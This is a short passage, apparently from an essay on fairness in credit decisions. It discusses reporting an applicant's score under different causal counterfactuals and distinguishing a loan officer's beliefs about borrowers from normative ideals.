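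The auditor can report the rows separately instead. The applicant scores 9 in the world as it is, between 12 and 14 without the direct effect, and 20 if group membership makes no difference. The range from 12 to 14 comes from uncertainty about the facts, which carries over into any ideal built from them, while the differences between the rows come from the choice of ideal. A bank with the German data could likewise report how gender seems to affect repayment and how uncertain the arrow's weight is. It could then report separately whom it would approve without that effect, and which group's level it used to remove it.

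This only works if the bank knows which kind of model each officer holds. It could ask the second officer what evidence would persuade him to put the missing arrow back. If enough repayment records would persuade him, his model is a belief about borrowers, and it may be wrong. If no records could change his mind, his model is an ideal, and the bank shouldn't use it to predict who will repay.
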